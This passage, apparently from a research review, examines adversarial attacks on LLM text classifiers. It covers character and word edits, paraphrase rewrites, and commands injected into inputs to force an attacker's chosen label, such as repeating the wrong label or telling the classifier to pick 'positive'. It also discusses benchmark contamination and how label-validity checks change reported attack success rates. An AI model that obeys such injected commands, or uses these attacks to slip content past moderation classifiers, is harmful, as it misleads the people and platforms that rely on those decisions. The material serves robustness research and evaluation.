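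Instruction tuning doesn't remove the sensitivity to wording either. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) describes another group's finding that a tuned T5 resisted altered instructions when given worked examples, but less well without them.

Instructions to resist attacks also didn't help much in 2023. Wang and colleagues warned GPT-4 that an adversary might use typos, grammatical errors and synonyms, and told it to ignore them. Its accuracy on AdvGLUE was 78.4% with the warning and 78.2% without. Such a warning doesn't identify the word an attacker has replaced, and a well-chosen synonym looks like ordinary text.

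### Have models already seen the test questions?

The training data of newer models may include old public test sets, which could make these models look more robust than they are. A model might have learned the altered text with its correct label, or it might recognise the original text behind a small edit and repeat the original label. In either case, it would do worse on a new review with the same kind of edit.

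AdvGLUE++ is vulnerable to both, since it starts from public questions and has itself been public since 2023. It has also been used for training deliberately. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) trains models on 40% of the samples in each task to make them more robust and tests them on another 20%. That is a legitimate experiment, but the full benchmark would no longer be a fair test of a model trained on these samples.

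Little evidence suggests that such exposure explains the recent results. If Qwen2.5 had learned the altered texts with their labels, it should not have lost 63 points of accuracy on detecting duplicate questions. It may still have learned the originals, which would raise its clean accuracy and make the drop look larger. Flan-T5's instruction tuning included data similar to the film reviews in the test by Yang and colleagues, but this didn't make it robust.

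PromptAttack avoids part of the problem by generating new edits, although its 2023 tests also began with GLUE questions. A better test would apply the same attack to old public reviews and to reviews written after the model's training ended. If the model resisted the attack only on the old reviews, the likely reason would be that it had memorized them. None of these studies makes that comparison.

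### Reasoning before answering

A model that reasons before answering could work out the original spelling of an altered word, weigh the evidence for each label, or notice that a sentence in the input is an instruction. But it could also accept a false premise and reason from it to the wrong answer.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned. Longer reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attacks' success rate approached zero, but there were important exceptions in which longer reasoning didn't help. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks, so the improvement came from the longer reasoning.

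Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when attackers could access the intermediate reasoning, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. The benefit therefore depends partly on whether a service hides the reasoning.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps most when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. On this view, adversarial training and reasoning reinforce each other, and extra reasoning does little for a model that can't interpret the attacked input. This would mean that reasoning helps classifiers least against unfamiliar attacks, where they need it most, and it could explain some of the exceptions.

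There is little evidence on classification itself, and it is less encouraging. Step-by-step reasoning didn't protect GPT-3.5 from PromptAttack in 2023, nor did it protect StartLux AutoThink from the attacks in JevAdvBench. However, GPT-3.5 wasn't specially trained to reason, and AutoThink reasons only when its confidence is low.

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a different task, adding short, irrelevant prefixes to mathematics problems. Developers can also put the reasoning in a separate filter. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) uses DeepSeek's reasoning model to detect and repair altered text. Such a filter could help a classifier that doesn't reason, but the extra call would add delay and expense to every message.

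### Current models still lose accuracy

No study described here attacks ordinary text classification by the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026 with reasoning switched on and off, or compares versions of these models with and without adversarial training. The tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as content moderators show that guided rewriting still works on fairly recent models, but they don't separate the effects of reasoning and adversarial training.

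Among decision models in DecisionRobust, OpenAI's Decisions had the best result on altered texts. Its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 77.9% on those texts and from 85.3% to 57.2% when attacked with commands. The altered texts came from attacks on Jev, so a search for alterations that fool Decisions would probably lower its accuracy further.

How robust Jev appears depends heavily on the attack used to test it. On film reviews, Lan and colleagues tried two of PromptAttack's sentence-level rules, which succeeded 3% and 6% of the time after automatic checks that the label still held. Charmer, which searches for effective character edits, succeeded 59% of the time under the same checks. Across four datasets, Charmer used an average of about 5,800 queries per decision, compared with about 15 for each PromptAttack rule.

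## Whether the altered text still deserves its original label

An attack may change a text's correct label as well as the classifier's answer. If a rewrite turns a hostile comment into a mild one, the classifier should change its label, but counting every changed label would still treat this as a successful attack. In October 2026, Lan and colleagues reported that edits to the text changed 69.7% of Jev's correct decisions. The rate fell to 36.6% when they counted only cases where two other LLMs still gave the altered text its original label. Such checks account for much of the disagreement over small edits. They don't explain why PromptAttack failed on newer models in 2025, because that test used no filter.

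### When the new label is right

Suppose a classifier correctly labels the comment "Only an idiot would move here, so get lost" as toxic. An LLM rewrites it as "This town may not suit everyone", and the classifier now labels it harmless. Most readers would agree with the new label.

*LLM in the Loop* uses an LLM to clean up online discussion by rephrasing hateful comments as non-hateful ones with the same content. The correct label for the rewritten comments is "not hateful." Sultana and colleagues require an adversarial text to keep the original meaning, but some of the softened messages from their Deceptor attacks may meet that requirement and still deserve a new label.

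Keeping a text's meaning and keeping its label are different requirements. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of sorting passages into modern and early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label. An edit can also change the meaning but not the label, as when a positive review is altered to praise the photography instead of the acting.

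Suppose a classifier correctly labels 100 hostile comments, and an attack changes its answer on 60 of them. Careful readers find that 25 of those 60 rewrites are no longer hostile. The attack success rate (ASR) is 60% if the researchers count those 25 as successes and 35% if they count them as failures.

| Treatment | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Count every changed answer | 60/100 | 60% |
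| Count the 25 mild rewrites as failed attacks | 35/100 | 35% |
| Leave the 25 mild rewrites out altogether | 35/75 | 47% |
| Count them as failed, with a strict filter that also rejects 20 hostile rewrites | 15/100 | 15% |

Lan and colleagues count such rewrites as failures, while Hu and colleagues leave them out. A filter can make an attack look weak. In the last row, the classifier mislabels 35 hostile comments, but the published rate includes only 15 of them.

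An attack that keeps searching until the label flips is more likely to produce text that no longer deserves its original label, because a good classifier also changes its answer when the right answer changes. These false successes make up a larger share of all successes when the classifier is better at resisting harmless edits. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) reports this pattern for older attacks on sentiment classifiers, where the attacks that fooled the classifier more often were also worse at preserving the sentiment that human readers saw.

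### What each check misses

The simplest check limits the share of words that an attacker may change. It takes little compute, but changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) found no correlation between the number of altered words and whether readers still gave a text its original label.

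Embedding similarity compares two texts as lists of numbers, u and v, that a model computes from them. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the lists:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u^{\top}v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Two sentence embeddings have a similarity score of 1 when they point in the same direction. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the score mainly reflects the topic and can miss a negation, as in "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white". *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the two sentences gave 0.98. A filter requiring a score of at least 0.97 would therefore have accepted the negation but rejected the harmless edit.

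LLM judges can understand negation, but an altered text may mislead them too. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o assessed film reviews that five attacks had altered to fool BERT. It agreed with the original labels on only 61% to 66% of the altered reviews, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered ones. Either many edits had changed the sentiment or they had fooled GPT-4o as well, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) finds that LLM judges remain vulnerable to deliberate attacks, especially one that combines several kinds of injected text.

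The judge's criteria also matter. *S1-Evo* (2026) tests an attack that adds misleading context to a decision model's input. Three LLM judges found that 96.75% of 400 successful additions left the correct answer unchanged. Hu and colleagues also added text, but after review they kept only 43% of the irrelevant background and 69% of the flawed arguments. Their additions may have been worse, or their reviewers may have been stricter.

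That review had three stages. An LLM first voted three times on whether the original answer still held. Every text that had caused any model to answer wrongly was then checked against stricter criteria, and a text that failed was removed only if an LLM from another company agreed. The last stage reduces the risk of removing valid attacks because one LLM was too strict. Unsuccessful texts were not checked against the stricter criteria, so some invalid ones probably stayed in the denominator and slightly lowered the success rate. For attacks using new answer options that differed from the correct one by a detail, the review cut the success rate from 38.4% to 8.3% because many of the new options were also correct.

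Repeated attempts magnify small flaws in any check. If each of nine rewrites had a 5% chance of changing the text's correct label and still passing the check, 37% of texts would produce at least one false success. In a related field, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected the success rates of jailbreaks for the judge's false alarms. In one comparison, the attack that had looked strongest was the weakest after the correction.

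### What human readers found

Human readers are the natural judges of whether a change preserves a text's label. Dyrmishi and colleagues showed 378 adults short reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine word-replacement attacks. A small BERT-type classifier had misclassified all the altered reviews. Readers gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the originals.

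The researchers conclude that people would classify 28% of the altered texts differently, but people also disagreed with the label on 11% of the originals. A rough correction is possible. Let v be the share of altered texts that still deserve their label, and suppose that readers label these as accurately as the originals and the rest as accurately as reversed reviews. Then

$$0.888\,v + 0.112\,(1-v) = 0.719, \qquad v \approx 0.78$$

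On that assumption, the attacks reversed about 22% of the texts. If they instead made texts so ambiguous that readers had to guess, the same figures would mean that about 44% had become ambiguous.

Readers gave the original label to only 55% of the texts altered by BAE and CLARE, which is little better than guessing. Both attacks use a language model to propose words. The figure was 71% for BERT-Attack and 86% for TextFooler, the latter close to the result for unaltered reviews.

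How researchers ask people to judge altered text also affects the result. The five volunteers who accepted at least 85% of the altered instructions from Zhu and colleagues compared each with its original. Morris and colleagues warn that people may call two passages similar just because they differ by a few words. In the labeling part of the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers saw the altered text alone, so they could not base their judgment on the original.

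Readers suspected 60% of the attacked reviews of having been altered by a computer, compared with 21% of the originals. How much this matters depends on the attacker. Someone sending a phishing email has to convince the victim, so awkward wording defeats the email's purpose, but someone posting fake reviews in bulk may not care whether they read well.

### The same attack under stricter rules

Morris and colleagues measured how much the rules matter by changing them for one attack, TextFooler. They asked people to rate whether its edits preserved the meaning, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". The average was 3.28, near "not sure". In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT relabeled the review as negative, and a reader might well do the same.

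The researchers then raised the minimum similarity between an old word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. With these rules, people on average agreed that the meaning was preserved, but the attacks' success rates against BERT fell sharply.

| Task | Original rules (%) | Stricter rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, long | 85.0 | 13.9 |
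| Film reviews, single sentences | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| Reviews of businesses | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Inference, first dataset | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Inference, second dataset | 95.1 | 14.8 |

Most of the drop in the attack's success rate came from the limit on individual words. Without that limit, the attack succeeded 53% to 87% of the time, even with the other two rules in place. The grammar checker made almost no difference.

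The choice of search program affected the success rate far less than the rules did. On single-sentence film reviews, TextFooler's search succeeded 91.1% of the time under the original rules in this comparison, and a slower genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time. Under the stricter rules, the rates were 10.6% and 12.0%. An earlier paper had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for the genetic search, but Morris and colleagues attribute that difference to looser rules.

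Readers in the later survey gave the original label to 86% of TextFooler's successful edits, so the results above don't mean that eight in ten had the wrong label. Applying that share to the 86.6% success rate for single-sentence reviews would leave about 74%, compared with 10.6% under the stricter rules. The estimate is rough because the two studies attacked different models, but the gap is large. The stricter rules test whether an edit is a nearly exact and grammatical synonym, and many edits fail that test without changing a review from positive to negative. Some successful edits did pass, such as changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which led BERT to relabel the review as positive.

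### What AdvGLUE's filters removed

AdvGLUE, the fixed test set that later studies used to evaluate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, was heavily filtered. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) generated most of its examples by attacking BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, then discarded examples in four steps. The table shows the losses at each step, averaged over five word-level attacks and five tasks.

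| Outcome | Share of successful examples (%) |
|---|---|
| Did not fool all three classifiers | 54.6 |
| Changed more than 15% of the words | 25.9 |
| Fewer than four of five readers agreed on a label | 7.7 |
| Readers agreed on a different label | 4.6 |
| Kept | 7.2 |

Readers rejected only 12% of the adversarial examples in Wang, Xu and colleagues' study. More than half were discarded because they failed to fool a second or third model, which isn't evidence about whether their labels still hold. This breakdown doesn't support the abstract's claim that around 90% of the examples changed the original meaning or misled human annotators. TextFooler's success rate on film reviews fell from 95.4% to 9.0% after all four filtering steps, mostly because its examples failed to fool the other models.

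Even among the examples they saw, which were 19.5% of the total, readers rejected about 63%. These examples were an unusual selection because each had fooled three classifiers. An edit that truly changes the correct label will usually change all three predictions, while one that exploits a quirk of BERT often won't. The first filter therefore probably raised the share of invalid examples among those readers saw.

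Readers rejected typos much less often than synonyms. On film reviews, they rejected about 22% of the TextBugger examples they saw and 63% of the TextFooler examples. Readers, like the models that corrected altered instructions, can probably restore a misspelled word more easily than a replaced one.

The readers also made mistakes. They had all passed a qualifying test, but individually they were right on only 80.4% of ordinary inference questions. If their errors had been independent, the rule that four of five must agree on the right label would have rejected about a quarter of good, unaltered questions. Some doubtful edits also got through. One altered question asks which strangers have "infected" your life rather than "influenced" it, but is still labeled a duplicate of a question about influence.

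### How DecisionRobust checked its labels

Lan and colleagues started with 1,332 samples from 16 sources, including film reviews, spam messages, knowledge questions and requests that a program has to match to the right tool. They produced 10,093 altered versions, about eight per sample, by attacking Jev. They gave the same versions to five other decision models and counted a model as fooled on a sample if any version changed its correct answer.

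GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash then answered each altered question without seeing the correct answer. If either model got it wrong, that version no longer counted as a success. The table also includes a separate test of injected commands. All figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Edits, all changed answers | Edits, label checked | Commands in the text | Commands in the instruction |
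|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.7 | 36.6 | 46.3 | 32.7 |
| KEV | 49.1 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 14.8 |
| AutoTrust | 48.8 | 12.5 | 57.2 | 35.9 |
| OpenJEV | 45.4 | 12.8 | 67.2 | 78.0 |
| Bosun | 38.9 | 22.5 | 45.9 | 21.5 |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.6 |

Random variation explains little of Jev's result. When Lan and colleagues sent Jev each unaltered request eight times, it made at least one error on 0% to 10% of samples, depending on the source.

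The check also changed which attacks looked strongest. These are the rates on Jev for two of the sources, before and after it.

| Attack | Film reviews, all | Film reviews, checked | Knowledge questions, all | Knowledge questions, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer (characters) | 94.9 | 59.2 | 95.1 | 28.4 |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 22.4 | 18.4 | 52.9 | 11.8 |
| SememePSO (words) | 64.3 | 13.3 | 92.2 | 19.1 |
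| TextFooler (words) | 30.6 | 12.2 | 83.8 | 6.9 |
| SCPN (paraphrase) | 12.2 | 1.0 | 25.5 | 2.0 |

TextFooler outperformed DeepWordBug on both sources before the check but did worse than it afterwards. As in AdvGLUE, texts with misspellings kept their original label more often than texts with replaced words. One successful edit changed "god awful" to "god aiful" in a negative review. Jev and three of the other five models then classified the review as positive, though few people would misread it.

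But the check can also discard valid attacks. If "aiful" had also fooled GPT-5 mini, the edit would have counted as a failure. Because the judges are LLMs, the check is most likely to remove edits that mislead LLMs in general, which are the most useful ones to an attacker. Requiring both judges to be right increases the number of valid attacks rejected. If each judge were right on 90% of valid texts and their errors were independent, the check would reject 19% of them.

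One source asks which way a market price will move, which is hard to predict even without an attack. Jev was right on only 71 of 120 unaltered samples, and two judges with the same accuracy and independent errors would both be right about 35% of the time. The judges' difficulty with the task could therefore account for much of the fall in Jev's ASR on this source, from 85.9% to 19.7%. The fall from 98.0% to 20.4% on a search task built around negation is easier to attribute to invalid edits, because changing one word there can make a different passage the right answer.

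The check removed about three quarters of the successes on AutoTrust and OpenJEV, but less than half of those on Jev. This could be because many of the rejected edits changed the correct answer, which should change every good model's decision. Edits that mislead most LLMs would produce the same pattern. Human labels for the rejected texts could help tell these explanations apart, but people reviewed only texts that had already passed the LLM check. The share of Jev's decisions changed by valid edits is therefore probably between 36.6% and 69.7%.

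### Commands keep the original label

A command such as "select the answer 'positive'" adds no evidence about the film, so the correct label stays the same. Lan and colleagues therefore didn't apply the label check to commands in the text. On Jev, edits look stronger than commands if every changed answer counts, but weaker than commands in the text once the label check is applied. The edits also needed a search, while the commands came from four fixed templates.

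No template was best on every model. Repeating the wrong label several times worked best on KEV and Bosun. Among commands in the text, a request to check that the answer matched the attacker's choice worked best on Jev and OpenJEV. On the tool-selection task, Lan and colleagues' commands changed 96.7% of Jev's correct decisions, whereas Wu and Lim's stock commands redirected Jev less than 4% of the time. Lan and colleagues placed their commands at the end of a short request or in the instruction, which fits the earlier evidence that a command's position and how much of the input it takes up both matter.

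In the final test on 30 models, GLiNER2.5-Decide, a small 340-million-parameter model, had the lowest attack success rate for edits, at 11.4%, but commands led it to the attacker's chosen answer 55.3% of the time. The contrast is real, but the 11.4% is weak evidence of robustness because the model answered only about half of the unaltered questions correctly. Edits changed 8 of its 70 correct answers. InnerJev-27B shows the same contrast more convincingly. Its accuracy fell from 90.8% to 70.2% on edited texts and from 88.5% to 11.2% on texts with commands.

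### How much of the disagreement this explains

In word-replacement attacks, the rules for which replacements count as valid can explain even very large differences in success rate between studies. The same search against the same model succeeded on 91% of film reviews under one set of rules and 11% under another. A high success rate under loose rules and a low one under strict rules may therefore come from equally robust classifiers.

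The rules matter less for other attacks. PromptAttack's own filter lowered its success rate on GPT-3.5 by only 11 percentage points, and the later test in which its success rate fell sharply on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B used no filter.

Invalid rewrites probably don't explain the whole difference between PromptAttack and the Deceptors either. Dynamic Deceptor fooled GPT-4o on 47% to 97% of texts, depending on the dataset. Even if three quarters of those successes were invalid, the share the check removed on AutoTrust, the rates would still be 12% to 24%, compared with about 1% at most for PromptAttack. The rates for hateful tweets and toxic comments are the most doubtful because their labels depend partly on tone. Restating a false claim more politely leaves it false, unless the rewrite also weakens the claim.
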